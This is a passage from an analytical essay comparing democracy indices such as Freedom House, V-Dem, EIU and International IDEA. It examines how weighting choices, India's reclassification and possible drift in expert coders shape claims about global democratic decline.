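Freedom House asks 25 questions and gives each a score from 0 to 4, so the maximum is 100. Ten questions cover political rights, including elections, political competition and how government functions. The other 15 cover civil liberties, including free expression, the right to organise, the rule of law and personal freedoms. (An additional question can take away up to four points if a government is deliberately changing a territory's ethnic composition to tip the political balance.)

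An analyst reviews the year's events in a country and proposes scores. The analyst then defends them in a regional review meeting with Freedom House's staff and outside advisers, who can compare them with the scores of similar countries. The group aims for consensus. Analysts start from the previous year's scores and normally change one only if something happened during the year to justify it.

Freedom House labels a country Free, Partly Free or Not Free based on the average of two ratings, so countries with the same total score can get different labels. It converts the points for political rights and for civil liberties into separate ratings from 1 to 7, where 1 is best. An average of 2.5 or better makes a country Free, and 5.5 or worse makes it Not Free. A country with 30 points for political rights and 40 for civil liberties gets ratings of 2 and 3, so it is Free. A country with 28 and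 42 points has the same total of 70, but it gets two 3s and is only Partly Free.

Knutsen and colleagues, who work on a competing index, repeat an older criticism that Freedom House lacks a clearly specified concept of democracy, includes redundant questions and adds up the answers without justifying the method. Freedom House says it measures freedom, which is broader than democracy, so the first complaint matters most when people use its scores as a democracy index. Freedom House also publishes no uncertainty interval, so readers cannot tell whether everyone in the meeting readily agreed on a 2 or argued over whether it should be a 3.

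A meeting can reveal that one analyst is harsher than the others. Like V-Dem's model, it is much less likely to reveal a change in outlook that everybody shares. Starting from last year's score gives some protection, because a general sense that things are getting worse should not be enough to lower it. But the group still has to decide which events are serious enough to justify deducting a point, and its standard can change over time.

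### What the other indices measure

V-Dem's electoral index correlates at 0.90 with Freedom House's political-rights ratings and at 0.85 with Polity, an older American dataset. Much of this agreement comes from easy cases, since any reasonable index ranks Norway far above North Korea. Indices with such similar country scores can still differ on whether the global average has fallen by a few points since 2006.

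Polity rates countries from −10 to 10 on how rulers gain office, how much institutions constrain them, and how open political competition is. It mostly leaves out civil liberties and does not measure how many people can vote. The United States, for example, had Polity's top score for decades before 1920, when the Constitution first barred states from denying women the vote.

The Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of the company that publishes *The Economist*, uses a broader concept of democracy. Its 60 questions cover elections, civil liberties, the functioning of government, political participation and political culture, and it draws on opinion surveys as well as experts. A country's score can therefore fall because fewer people vote or more people say they want a strong leader, even if its institutions have not changed.

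International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation based in Stockholm, publishes separate scores for representation, rights, the rule of law and participation instead of one overall score. Because it takes many of its indicators from V-Dem, agreement between the two is weaker evidence of a trend than agreement between independent sources.

Yes-or-no classifications record only whether a country is a democracy. In the best-known one, called ACLP after its four creators' initials, a country counts as a democracy if it has an elected legislature, a directly or indirectly elected executive, and more than one party competing in elections, and if a government has lost an election and handed over power. A country can lose its independent courts and much of its free press and still meet all these criteria.

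The handover rule also takes more judgment than it seems to. Botswana held regular multiparty elections after independence in 1966, but the same party won all of them until 2024. Until then, nobody could observe whether it would leave office after a defeat, so researchers using the rule classified the country as a dictatorship. Once a ruling party loses and leaves, researchers have to decide how many of the earlier years to reclassify as democratic, based on how long they think the same political system has been in place.

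## How large the decline is

The average country scores about a tenth lower on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index than it did in 2012. If countries are weighted by population, the fall is about three tenths and began in 2003. Both figures come from the same country scores, so the size of the decline depends heavily on how researchers combine them.

### Four ways to average the world

Nord and colleagues weight the LDI in four ways.

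| Weight of each country | Question | Peak | Fall from peak by 2025 | 2025 level matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | How democratic is the average country? | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| Population | How democratic is the average person's country? | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| Territory | How democratic is the country around the average square kilometre of land? | – | – | 1989 |
| GDP | How democratic is the country that produces the average dollar of output? | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | No year in the past 50 |

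The country average has fallen by about 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale, the population-weighted average by about 0.12 and the GDP-weighted average by about 0.22. Even the smallest of these declines is larger than V-Dem's estimated measurement error, and it has been statistically significant at the 95% level since 2020.

V-Dem's researchers prefer to weight by population because democracy means rule by the people, so it matters how many people enjoy it. They do not think progress in the Seychelles or Timor-Leste makes up for losses in India or the United States. This is a good reason when the aim is to describe how people live, but a weaker one when the aim is to learn whether democracies have become more likely to fail. For that purpose each country is a separate case, and a population-weighted average depends too much on a few governments. India has nearly 18% of the world's people, so a fall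 of 0.2 in its score would by itself lower the world average by about 0.036, almost a third of the whole decline since 2003.

India accounts for only part of the decline. In *Democracy Report 2025*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2025) found that the population-weighted average for 2024 was back to its 1985 level with India included, and to its 1990 level without it.

The GDP-weighted average can fall even if no country becomes less democratic. Suppose a democracy that scores 0.8 produces 90% of the world's output, and an autocracy that scores 0.1 produces the rest. The weighted average is 0.73. If the autocracy then grows faster until it produces 20%, the average drops to 0.66, although neither country's score has changed. China's economic growth has had this effect. In the 2025 edition, the GDP-weighted average was at its lowest in more than 50 years, but without China it was only back to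 its 1980 level.

In 2000, the GDP-weighted average was far above the country average because the largest economies were mostly democracies. The two are now almost equal, at about 0.38 and 0.37. The GDP-weighted average may matter more for AI than the population figures, since building advanced AI is expensive. But part of the change since 2000 comes from an autocracy growing richer rather than from democracies becoming less democratic.

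The decline remains when countries are weighted by land area instead of population. Few questions about democracy depend on land area, but this is a useful check because it gives Russia and Australia far more weight, and India and Bangladesh far less.

### Democracies, autocracies and countries in between

V-Dem counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Thirteen of the democracies and eight of the autocracies are in the grey zone near the boundary, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The extremes of this range are unlikely, because nearly all the borderline judgments would have to be wrong in the same direction. The highest count in any year was 95, in 2016. A loss of eight democracies in nine years is small compared with the uncertainty, so by itself it is weak evidence of a decline.

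The changes within each group are larger. Between 2009 and 2025, the total number of democracies fell only from 91 to 87, but the number of liberal democracies fell from 45 to 31 while the number of electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56. Most of the movement was therefore towards governments that still hold fair elections but face weaker courts and legislatures. The number of closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025.

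Nord and colleagues also classify 44 countries as autocratizing in 2025 and 18 as democratizing, compared with 73 democratizing in 1992. The autocratizing countries have 41% of the world's population, and the democratizing countries have 5%.

Of the 44 countries in decline, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies, according to *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels* (2026), a summary by Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy. The other 13 are still democracies. The remaining 16 countries were already autocracies when their decline began, so more than a third of the 44 are not cases of democratic backsliding.

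By V-Dem's measures, freedom of expression became substantially worse in 44 countries and better in 11 over the ten years to 2025. Elections became less free and fair in 22 countries and more free and fair in seven. Over the ten years to 2000, freedom of expression improved in 52 countries and worsened in five.

### Freedom House and the reclassification of India

Freedom House's *NEW REPORT* (2026), the press release for its annual survey, reports a twentieth consecutive year of decline. Political rights and civil liberties deteriorated in 54 countries during 2025 and improved in 35. The share of the world's people living in countries rated Free has fallen from 46% two decades ago to 21%.

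The yearly count doesn't measure the size of the changes. A country that loses one point out of 100 counts as much as Guinea-Bissau, which lost eight after a coup. More than half of the 195 countries Freedom House covers had no net change.

The share of people living in Free countries has more than halved, yet the number of Free countries has risen from 87 in 2005 to 88. Of the original 87, 76 have been Free throughout, and 12 other countries are Free now. Populous countries must therefore have left the category while smaller ones joined it. The three that joined in 2025, Bolivia, Fiji and Malawi, have fewer than 40 million people combined.

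India was by far the largest country to leave the Free category. Freedom House moved it to Partly Free in its 2021 edition. The United Nations estimates that India had about 17.5% of the world's people in 2005 and has almost 18% now. If Freedom House still rated India as Free, the share of people living in Free countries would be about 39% instead of 21%, and it would have fallen by 7 percentage points instead of 25. Reclassifying India therefore accounts for roughly seven tenths of the fall.

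Outside India, the share of people living in Free countries fell from about 35% to about 26% between the two years. Some of that decline comes from faster population growth in countries that were never Free, particularly in Africa, rather than from countries losing their Free status.

India's total score fell only from 71 to 67 in the 2021 edition. The country had been exactly on the boundary, with a 2 for political rights and a 3 for civil liberties, and the lost points turned the 3 into a 4. Two more points for civil liberties would have kept it Free. The four-point drop would barely show in an average of country scores, but it moved more than a billion people out of the Free category. Conversely, India's category would not have changed if conditions there had become much worse but stopped just short of the boundary.

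V-Dem's population shares have the same weakness. By its classification, half the world's people lived in democracies in 2005 and 26% do now. It has since reclassified India, Indonesia and Mexico, which together have about 23% of the world's people, as electoral autocracies. If V-Dem still counted them as democracies, the share would be about 49%, almost the same as in 2005. The claim that three quarters of humanity live under autocracy therefore depends mainly on how one classifies India, and to a lesser extent on Indonesia and Mexico, which are both in the grey zone between democracy and autocracy.

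### How the headline year moved from 1985 to 1978

In March 2025, V-Dem reported that democracy for the average person was back to its 1985 level. A year later, it reported that democracy was back to its 1978 level. Most of that seven-year jump comes from how V-Dem picks the year, rather than from further decline.

V-Dem finds the comparison year by going back through past averages until it reaches one as low as the latest. If the average barely changed over some earlier period, a small drop today can move the comparison year across that whole period. Suppose the world average rose by 0.002 a year from 1978 to 1985, or 0.014 in total. A fall of 0.014 today would then move the comparison year from 1985 to 1978. If the average had risen by 0.014 a year instead, the same fall would move the comparison year back by only one year.

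Some of the drop happened during 2025. The United States' LDI score fell by 24% that year, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* (2026). But the country has only about 4% of the world's people, so even a 24% fall from a perfect score would have lowered the population-weighted average by no more than 0.01.

V-Dem recalculates past scores every year, which can also change the comparison year, and the other weightings suggest that it did. Between the same two editions, the comparison year for the country average moved back from 1996 to 1995, while the one for the territory-weighted average moved forward from 1986 to 1989. Another year of decline cannot by itself bring the comparison year closer to the present. Either the territory-weighted average rose in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in a country as large as the United States, or V-Dem's revisions changed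 the comparison.

The revisions are clearer in individual countries. Democracy Without Borders' *Autocracies outnumber democracies for the first time in 20 years* (2025) lists Mexico and Nigeria among the electoral democracies in V-Dem's 2025 edition, which covered events through 2024. The 2026 edition classifies Mexico as an autocracy, but Democracy Without Borders does not list it among the countries that changed type during 2025, so V-Dem evidently revised its assessment of earlier years. Nigeria is on that list as an autocracy that became a democracy in 2025, so V-Dem must also have revised its classification of Nigeria for 2024.

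Three countries on the list moved from democracy to autocracy, and three moved the other way. The number of democracies fell from 88 in one edition to 87 in the next, but this probably also reflects a revision rather than a net loss during the year.

India probably helps explain why the matching year is 1978. From 1975 to 1977, Indira Gandhi's government ruled under a state of emergency, jailing opponents and censoring the press. India then had about 15% of the world's people, so its return to competitive politics would have raised the population-weighted average abruptly. Nord and colleagues find that democracy for the average person in South and Central Asia is now back to its level in 1976, during the emergency.

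The percentage fall since the peak is a better guide to the size of the decline than the phrase "back to 1978", because it does not depend on how little the average level of democracy was changing half a century ago. Nor does the phrase mean that the world's governments resemble those of 1978. There were only 36 democracies in 1975, fewer than half as many as now.

### Where the other indices disagree

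The Economist Intelligence Unit's (EIU) *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) has the most optimistic result for 2025. It finds that democracy stabilised after eight years of decline, with almost three quarters of countries keeping or improving their scores. Seven countries changed category, five of them for the better. France became a "full democracy" again, and Malawi, Paraguay, Romania and Senegal became "flawed democracies". When it announced the results, EIU (2026) said they suggested an end to the global democratic recession.

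EIU's world average fell from 5.52 out of 10 in 2006 to a record low of 5.17 in 2024 (EIU 2025). It rose by only 0.02 in 2025, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Democracy stabilizes globally after eight years of decline, EIU says*, and is still about 6% below its 2006 level. Some of the improvements also had little to do with institutions. Denmark rose in the rankings partly because its people rallied behind the government during the dispute with the United States over Greenland. France has moved back and forth between "full" and "flawed" democracy for years.

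EIU's average gives every country the same weight, regardless of population. In North America, for example, the index covers two countries. Canada's score rose by 0.4 in 2025 and that of the United States fell by 0.2, so the regional average rose by 0.1. Weighted by population, the average would have fallen by about 0.14, because the United States has more than eight times as many people as Canada.

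The same problem affects the world average, which counts every country equally. The five largest improvements were in Gabon, Bolivia, Canada, Sri Lanka and Argentina, which together have less than 2% of the world's people. India's score fell by 0.33, one of the largest falls anywhere. If EIU's index were weighted by population, India alone would have lowered the world average by about 0.06, three times as much as the average actually rose. Scores in Pakistan, the Philippines and the United States also fell, so these populous countries did not offset India's decline. EIU's evidence suggests that the average country stopped losing ground in 2025, but it does not show that this holds when countries are weighted by population.

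EIU and V-Dem therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both find that the average country is less democratic than at its peak, by 6% in one index and 10% in the other. They differ mainly over the latest year, and one year is too short to show whether a trend has ended.

International IDEA finds that most measures of democracy are stable, but that most of the changes are declines. According to its *Global Democracy Report* (2026), 2025 was the eleventh year in a row in which more countries declined than improved, the longest such run since its records began in 1975. About 57% of countries declined on at least one key indicator between 2020 and 2025. Yet *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) finds that 81% of indicator readings across all countries did not change.

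These two percentages are compatible, because a country needs only one decline to be among the 57%. If an index had 30 indicators that moved independently, and each had a 3% chance of declining, about 60% of countries would have at least one decline. The 57% figure therefore means little without the matching figure for improvements. International IDEA's previous edition reported that 54% of countries had declined on at least one factor over five years, and 32% had advanced on at least one. Declines were clearly more widespread than advances, but the gap is much smaller than the 54% alone suggests.

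The Bertelsmann Transformation Index (BTI), from a German foundation, classifies countries as democracies or autocracies. The Sun Daily's *Bertelsmann Stiftung BTI Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 56% of the 137 countries covered are now autocracies, whereas most were democracies when the survey began twenty years ago. The BTI covers developing countries and countries that have recently changed their political or economic systems, but leaves out the long-established Western democracies. Including them would probably put democracies slightly ahead. The BTI therefore agrees with V-Dem on the direction of change, but it does not show that most of the world's countries are autocracies.

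Freedom House counts one more Free country now than in 2005. This differs from other measures partly because Freedom House has a middle category. Of the 59 countries it rated Partly Free in 2005, 19 are now Not Free and only nine are Free. A classification with only two categories would have counted some of those 19 as democracies in 2005 and as autocracies today, but a count of Free countries leaves out all 19 in both years.

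The indices also classify some countries differently, including India, the most populous. V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy, Freedom House rates it Partly Free, and EIU still considers it a flawed democracy. BTI (2026) lists India among the countries where a dominant party lost its majority, which is unlikely where elections are a formality. But electoral autocracies can also hold competitive elections, so the result does not settle how India should be classified.

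The indices also disagree about political upheavals. In Nepal, protests led by young people forced a change of government in 2025. EIU cut Nepal's score by 0.59, one of the two largest falls that year, but Business Today's *Trump undermining rule of law?* reports that International IDEA highlighted positive developments there. International IDEA also found progress in Bangladesh, where an interim government took over after a 2024 uprising, but V-Dem downgraded the country to a closed autocracy, and EIU criticised the interim government for suspending the former ruling party's activities. Researchers have to decide how much credit to give a country for removing a bad government before voters have elected a replacement.

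Argentina is harder to explain this way. EIU gave it one of the five largest improvements of 2025, while Nord and colleagues at V-Dem name its autocratization as one reason democracy in Latin America is falling again. Both could be right, since V-Dem is describing a decline over several years and EIU a change over one, but they give opposite impressions of the country's direction.

### What holds under every weighting

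All four of V-Dem's averages are lower than at any time between the late 1990s and the early 2020s. EIU's average is lower than in 2006, and International IDEA and Freedom House have found more countries declining than improving for at least a decade. The direction of change since the 2000s is the same whatever the weighting.

The decline is also larger when big countries count for more. When countries are weighted by population, territory or GDP, the average level of democracy has always fallen back to that of an earlier year than when they are counted equally. Large and rich countries have therefore done worse than small ones, or the autocracies among them have gained weight in these averages, or both.

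Free speech has declined in more countries than any other aspect of democracy in V-Dem's data. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026) finds that the world average for personal expression has fallen by 17% over two decades, and the averages for media freedom and due process by 15% each, the largest falls among its 25 indicators. International IDEA puts freedom of expression and of the press at their lowest in more than 30 years.

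Several familiar claims depend on the choice of measure. The claim that most people live under autocracy depends largely on how India is classified. The number of democracies has fallen by V-Dem's best estimate, but Freedom House's count of Free countries has not. The world has more democracies than it did 50 years ago, and the average country is more democratic, but the average weighted by GDP is lower.

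Since their peaks, the country average has fallen by about 0.003 a year, the population-weighted average by 0.005 and the GDP-weighted average by 0.009. If these rates continued through a five-year delay of transformative AI, the averages would fall by about another 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 respectively. A single country's score can fall several times as much in a year or two if its president sidelines the courts and the legislature.

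## Whether expert ratings overstate the decline

If the experts who rate countries for V-Dem and Freedom House have become stricter since the 2000s, part of the decline in scores may reflect their standards rather than what governments have done. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked instead at facts that take little judgment to record, such as whether ruling parties lose elections, and found almost no decline. The journal PS: Political Science & Politics published their article alongside several replies, including some from people who run V-Dem and Freedom House.

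### What Little and Meng counted

Little and Meng define democracy fairly narrowly, as a system in which parties compete in free and fair elections and the losers accept the results. They reason that leaders who ban rivals, take over the media or put loyalists in charge of elections usually want to stay in office, so if such behaviour had spread, incumbents should be losing less often or winning by more.

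The data mostly run from 1980 to 2020. Ruling parties lost a growing share of elections until about 2000, with no clear trend since. Winners' shares of votes and seats have fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted time in office 234 times. They tried to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34. Such attempts did not become more common over the period, and all 60 attempts took place in authoritarian or partly authoritarian countries.

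The evidence on the press is mixed. The number of journalists in jail for their work has risen since about 2000, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008. Freedom House warns against taking comfort from the fall in murders. A government that has already silenced the press has less reason to kill reporters. In Russia, 31 journalists died for their work before 2010 and only six afterward, yet independent Russian media now operate only from abroad.

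To summarise the trends, Little and Meng combine 12 indicators into one index.

| Subject | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Right to vote | Share of adults who may vote |
| Dominance of winners | Winner's share of the presidential vote; winning party's share of seats; years the ruling party has held power, up to 20; whether the ruling party lost the last election |
| Room for competition | Ratings of how competitive legislative and executive elections are; whether several parties could stand; absence of suspended elections, breached term limits and boycotts |
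| Rules for the leader | Whether the constitution sets term limits, a succession procedure and a way to dismiss the leader |

They convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1 and take a simple average for each country and year. They leave out the figures on journalists, which are zero for most countries in most years.

The index rises steeply at the end of the Cold War and more slowly after 2000. In 2020 it was near its peak, while V-Dem's and Freedom House's averages had fallen modestly. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, a rejoinder to their critics, Little and Meng describe their own index as mostly flat in recent years, with an even smaller decline at the end.

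### Coder drift or subtler methods

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap and think both may be partly right. One is coder drift, which their formal model represents as a common shock to the information all experts use, such as heavier press coverage of backsliding. The change in the average score then equals the real change in democracy plus the change in the error the experts share.

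Suppose experts rate the average country correctly at 0.53 in 2012. Ten years later, after reading far more about threats to democracy, every expert marks every country 0.03 too low. The average falls to 0.50 although no country has become less democratic. Recruiting twice as many experts would not help, because the new ones would have read the same news. If experts had instead been 0.03 too harsh in both years, both scores would be wrong but the measured change would be right.

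The scores alone cannot show how much of a fall is real. A measured drop of 0.03 could be entirely real, entirely the result of drift in experts' standards, or a real drop of 0.05 that growing leniency partly hides.

Experts might have become stricter for several reasons. Phones and social media make abuses easier to discover, so experts may hear about more of them even if the number stays the same. Many experts live in the United States, and worry about their own country may have led them to see backsliding elsewhere. Little and Meng also cite the political scientist Christopher Fariss, who made a similar argument about human rights in 2014. He argued that monitors had become better at finding abuses, so coders who relied on their reports had in effect become harsher.

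In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, Treisman suggests that some well-known biases may also lead experts to overstate the decline. People judge an event to be more likely when they can easily picture it, and a coup is easier to picture than a year of normal politics. They also pay more attention to bad news than to good. Treisman presents these as hypotheses and offers no evidence that they have affected anyone's ratings. He notes that intellectuals have been too pessimistic about democracy before. In 1984 the French writer Jean-François Revel suggested that democracy might prove to be a brief historical accident, and over the next ten years the number of democracies grew by 35.

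The other explanation is that leaders have switched to methods that observable indicators miss. Little and Meng model a leader who chooses between blatant violations, such as banning the opposition, and subtle ones, such as pressuring broadcasters. If leaders switched because the penalty for being seen to attack democracy rose, they should also commit fewer violations overall. If they switched because they became better at subtle methods, they should win more elections, and by larger margins, which the data do not show.

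The second reply assumes that leaders subvert institutions mainly to win votes. But a president may also want obedient courts so that he can avoid prosecution, enrich his friends or govern without obstruction, even if none of this wins him votes.

Little and Meng's reply also assumes that, without unfair advantages, incumbents would have been about as popular as before. But suppose ruling parties used to lose 35% of elections, and voters then became angrier with their governments. In fair contests 45% might now lose, but if control of the media saved some of them, the rate could stay at 35% even though elections had become less fair. Little and Meng acknowledge this possibility and say they know of no evidence for it. Without an estimate of how incumbents would have done in fair contests, a steady rate of defeat is only moderate evidence that elections have remained fair.

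### Problems with the index

Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom lead V-Dem, argue that Little and Meng's index does not measure democracy in any usual sense. Among countries that score at least 0.4 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, the two measures correlate at only 0.16. Because Little and Meng's index weights its 12 indicators equally, having no term limits lowers a country's score as much as letting nobody vote. Many solid parliamentary democracies have no term limits, and Erdoğan adopted term limits in Turkey while centralising power.

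The index can be badly wrong, as its scores for China and Turkey show. China gets a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because only four of the indicators have data for China and all four are easy to satisfy. Its score fell to 0.75 in 2018, when it removed its presidential term limit. Turkey's best score is for 1980, the year of a military coup.

The Chinese example also affects Little and Meng's results when they weight countries by population. Their index then falls from about 2018, and they attribute the unsteady trend largely to India and China. China had about 18% of the world's people, so its drop of 0.25 alone would have lowered the world average by about 0.045. Letting the president stay in office longer did remove a real restraint on him, but China was already a one-party state.

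In their rejoinder, Little and Meng repeat their warning against using the index to score individual countries. They care about the world average, where mistakes about Turkey may offset mistakes about another country. This works for random errors, but not for errors that all point in the same direction. Most of the indicators reach their top value long before a country is fully democratic. A legislature, for example, gets full marks for competitiveness once the largest party has less than 75% of the seats. A healthy democracy can therefore deteriorate a good deal before its score drops.

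Missing data may also make the world averages understate the decline. Knutsen and colleagues find that 43% of the yearly country scores lack at least a quarter of the indicators. Scores are more likely to be missing where V-Dem records a recent decline, so the averages leave out some of the places where democracy may have suffered most.

Knutsen and colleagues also think the line between fact and judgment is less clear than Little and Meng suggest. When two people code the same election for NELDA, a dataset that supplies several of the indicators, they agree 83% of the time on average and only 58% on the hardest question. Little and Meng find this objection puzzling because V-Dem itself separates factual variables from expert-coded ones, and its model assumes error only in the latter. The distinction is useful even if it is one of degree, because researchers can check a coder's claim about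 who won an election but have no similar way to check an expert's view that the campaign was unfair.

### Predicting expert scores from observable facts

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) makes better use of observable facts by having a computer learn from experts' earlier ratings how much each fact should count, rather than having the researchers decide. Two of the four researchers, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, also signed the V-Dem reply.

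Weitzel and colleagues gathered 26 observable indicators for 167 countries, such as parties' vote shares, changes of government and the regularity of elections. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each country's score on an existing index from these indicators. The training data ended before 2000, when few people were talking about democratic backsliding. They then gave the model the indicators for 2000 to 2022. Its predictions estimate how experts would have rated those years if the earlier relationship between indicators and ratings had held. They call this method observable-to-subjective score mapping.

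The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with every country counting equally.

| Index | Experts' scores | Scores predicted from observable facts |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's EDI | 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022, a fall of 0.037 | 0.553 in 2017 to 0.542 in 2022, a fall of 0.011 |
| Polity | 0.710 in 2015 to 0.705 in 2018, a fall of 0.005 | 0.710 in 2016 to 0.688 in 2022, a fall of 0.022 |
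| Freedom House | 0.586 in 2005 to 0.526 in 2022, a fall of 0.060 | 0.652 in 2017 to 0.641 in 2022, a fall of 0.011 |

Each row begins at the peak of the series. (Polity's own scores stop in 2018, so its two falls cover different periods.)

When the model predicts V-Dem's ratings from observable facts, the decline is about three tenths as large as in the ratings themselves and begins five years later. This predicted decline is within the model's margin of error. Weitzel and colleagues still count it as support for the conventional view that democracy is declining, but they stress how slight and recent the fall is, and suggest that "stasis, rather than backsliding" might be the better headline.

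The researchers also checked that the method can detect a decline at all. They trained the model on periods when democracy was spreading, then used it to predict the interwar years and the 1970s. It detected both downturns, so it is unlikely to be simply projecting past progress forward. But many of those earlier losses came from coups and from dictators who closed parliaments, which show up clearly in observable indicators. The test is weaker evidence that the model can detect a government that keeps its elections but takes over the courts.

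Since 2000, V-Dem's experts have rated ten countries, including Hungary, India, the Philippines, Thailand and Turkey, much lower than the model predicts from observable facts. If experts everywhere had become slightly stricter, most countries should show this gap. Several of the ten are instead well-known cases of elected leaders weakening the press or the courts, which favours the explanation that observable facts miss subtle methods. However, newspapers also cover these countries heavily, so drift caused by news coverage might be worst there too.

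The model predicted Freedom House's scores well until about 2005. After that, the average score fell steadily while the predictions kept rising until 2017. In its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded some questions and guidelines and went from 14 analysts to 23. By the 2023 edition it had 128. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that these changes altered how Freedom House turns events into scores. They found a similar break in the early 1990s, when Raymond Gastil, who had produced the ratings alone for many years, left the project.

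A single change of method would normally shift the scores once, not lower them steadily for nearly two decades. To cause that, the method would have to keep changing, perhaps because each new group of analysts noticed more abuses. Weitzel and colleagues do not show that this happened. Still, the break nearly coincides with the start of Freedom House's twenty-year run of declines, so that run is weaker evidence of a worldwide trend than its length suggests.

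### Tests for coder drift

Knutsen and colleagues looked for signs of drift in V-Dem's own data. If all experts had become gloomier, scores should have fallen everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries had a statistically clear fall in the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI), 11 had a clear rise, and more than 100 had neither. Experts lowered their ratings of free expression, censorship and the treatment of civil society most often, and their ratings of elections least often.

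Ratings have changed differently across subjects, which is the best evidence against general pessimism among experts. Experts also rate vote buying and the competence of election officials, and a pessimistic expert could mark those down as easily as press freedom. Ratings could still drift on some subjects and not others, if coverage of censorship has grown faster than coverage of vote buying, but that drift would have to be more selective than a general sense that democracy is in trouble.

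Three further tests are weaker.

V-Dem lets experts revise the scores they gave in earlier years. Knutsen and colleagues reasoned that increasingly pessimistic experts would lower those scores too. Fewer than 1.4% of experts changed any score for the EDI's variables in 2019 or later, and those who did were not consistently harsher. But a drift in experts' standards creates a false decline precisely when they do not revise their earlier scores. An expert who became stricter and applied the new standard to every year would lower the whole series and leave the trend unchanged.

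They also checked whether countries' scores had begun to move together, as a shared shock might cause, and found that yearly changes had become more varied. But V-Dem's average has fallen by only about 0.004 a year. A shared error large enough to explain that whole decline would be almost impossible to detect among much larger national changes, and if it were the same everywhere, it would not affect how varied the changes were.

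One study of disagreement among experts found no systematic pattern on a fairly factual question, whether parties boycotted an election. On whether elections were free and fair, experts disagreed more about recent years. This shows that the second question is harder to answer for recent years, but disagreement doesn't measure shared bias, because experts with the same bias could agree perfectly.

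Other researchers compared groups of experts. Bright Line Watch, an organisation founded in 2017 to monitor threats to American democracy, regularly surveys political scientists at American universities. Its members admit in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024) that they are the sort of people whose alarm might distort ratings. They found that respondents who had answered more of their surveys, coded for V-Dem or spoken out on Twitter about American democracy were no more pessimistic than the rest. According to Little and Meng, a study by Nils Weidmann found that coders who gave their ratings after particular events were no harsher either.

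These comparisons make it less likely that a few activists have skewed the results, but they cannot rule out Little and Meng's proposal that the outlook of active and inactive experts alike has changed.

Freedom House rejects the idea that its analysts live in an American echo chamber. In 2022, 72% of them were outside the United States. But analysts abroad can follow the same international news, so their location only partly protects against a shared change in outlook.

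Timing offers some evidence on whether growing attention to backsliding made experts rate countries more harshly. Little and Meng show that news reports of backsliding rose from 2000 to a peak in 2019, and that academic articles on it multiplied. Knutsen and colleagues reply that ten-year declines in V-Dem's ratings started becoming more common around 2000, years before the surge in academic articles, so real events may have driven both the ratings and the attention. The idea that ratings follow the news also fits poorly with 2020 and 2021, when reports of backsliding fell but V-Dem's average dropped faster than in the previous three years. Defenders of the drift explanation could answer that experts who have adopted stricter standards do not relax them when coverage subsides.

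### A leader who captures the press and the courts

The measures differ most when a leader weakens the institutions around elections but counts the votes honestly. Suppose a president defeats the ruling party in a democracy with a working constitution. In his first year, he fills the highest court with allies. In his second year, businessmen friendly to him buy the main television stations. He wins the next election, in year four, with 55% of the vote, up from 52%. In year eight, his party loses and he leaves office.

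| Event | Little and Meng's index | Scores predicted from observable facts | V-Dem's expert ratings | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: packs the court | Almost no change | Little or no change | LDI falls; EDI does not | Deducts points for the rule of law |
| Year 2: allies buy television stations | Almost no change | Little or no change | LDI and EDI fall | Deducts points for media freedom |
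| Year 4: wins an honest count | Falls | May fall | May fall further if experts consider the campaign unfair | May deduct points for elections |
| Year 8: loses and leaves | Rises | Probably rises | Recovers only as the court and press recover | Recovers only as the court and press recover |

Little and Meng's index falls in year four mainly because the ruling party did not lose. If all 12 indicators have data, that alone lowers the score by one twelfth, or about 0.08, while the president's larger share of the vote lowers it by less than 0.003. The index would fall by the same amount if he had left the court and the television stations alone and won 55% because voters liked him, so the score alone does not show whether a government has captured the democracy or is popular.

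Weitzel and colleagues acknowledge that if a government shuts down the opposition press, their predicted score will not reflect it until the next election, and then only if the ruling party does better as a result. They doubt that this delay matters much over two decades, since most countries hold elections regularly. They also suggest that media restrictions that never affect elections may not be very consequential, perhaps because citizens find other news online.

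Judging democracy by whether incumbents lose elections is reasonable if the purpose of a free press is to help voters remove bad governments. But courts and journalists also restrain governments between elections. Someone jailed after an unfair trial is still harmed, even if the president later loses office. Freedom House makes a similar point about Brazil, where Jair Bolsonaro's attacks on institutions had violent consequences even though he lost the 2022 election.

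Expert ratings have the opposite weakness. They register the packed court immediately, but experts have to judge how serious it is while events are still unfolding. Many elected leaders appoint sympathetic judges and quarrel with journalists, and Treisman warns that experts who know the stories of Erdoğan in Turkey and Viktor Orbán in Hungary may mistake this ordinary politics for the start of the same process. Neither kind of measure can establish at the outset where the country will be several years later.

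The party that held the US presidency lost the November 2024 election and handed over power the following January. The United States therefore began 2025 with the best possible mark on Little and Meng's measure of whether incumbents lose, but its score on V-Dem's LDI fell by 24% that year. Both can be accurate, because Little and Meng's measure records that voters removed a government, while the LDI reflects how experts judge what its successor did.

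In their 2024 article, Little and Meng declined to say whether the United States had become substantially less democratic under Donald Trump, but they rejected Polity's rating of the country. After the 2016 election, Polity gave the United States a lower score than it gave for the era of racial segregation, and by 2020 it rated the country the same as Somalia and Haiti. Little and Meng's criticism shows that experts can misjudge a prominent country, but it concerns Polity, whose global average had barely fallen.

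### What the exchange settled

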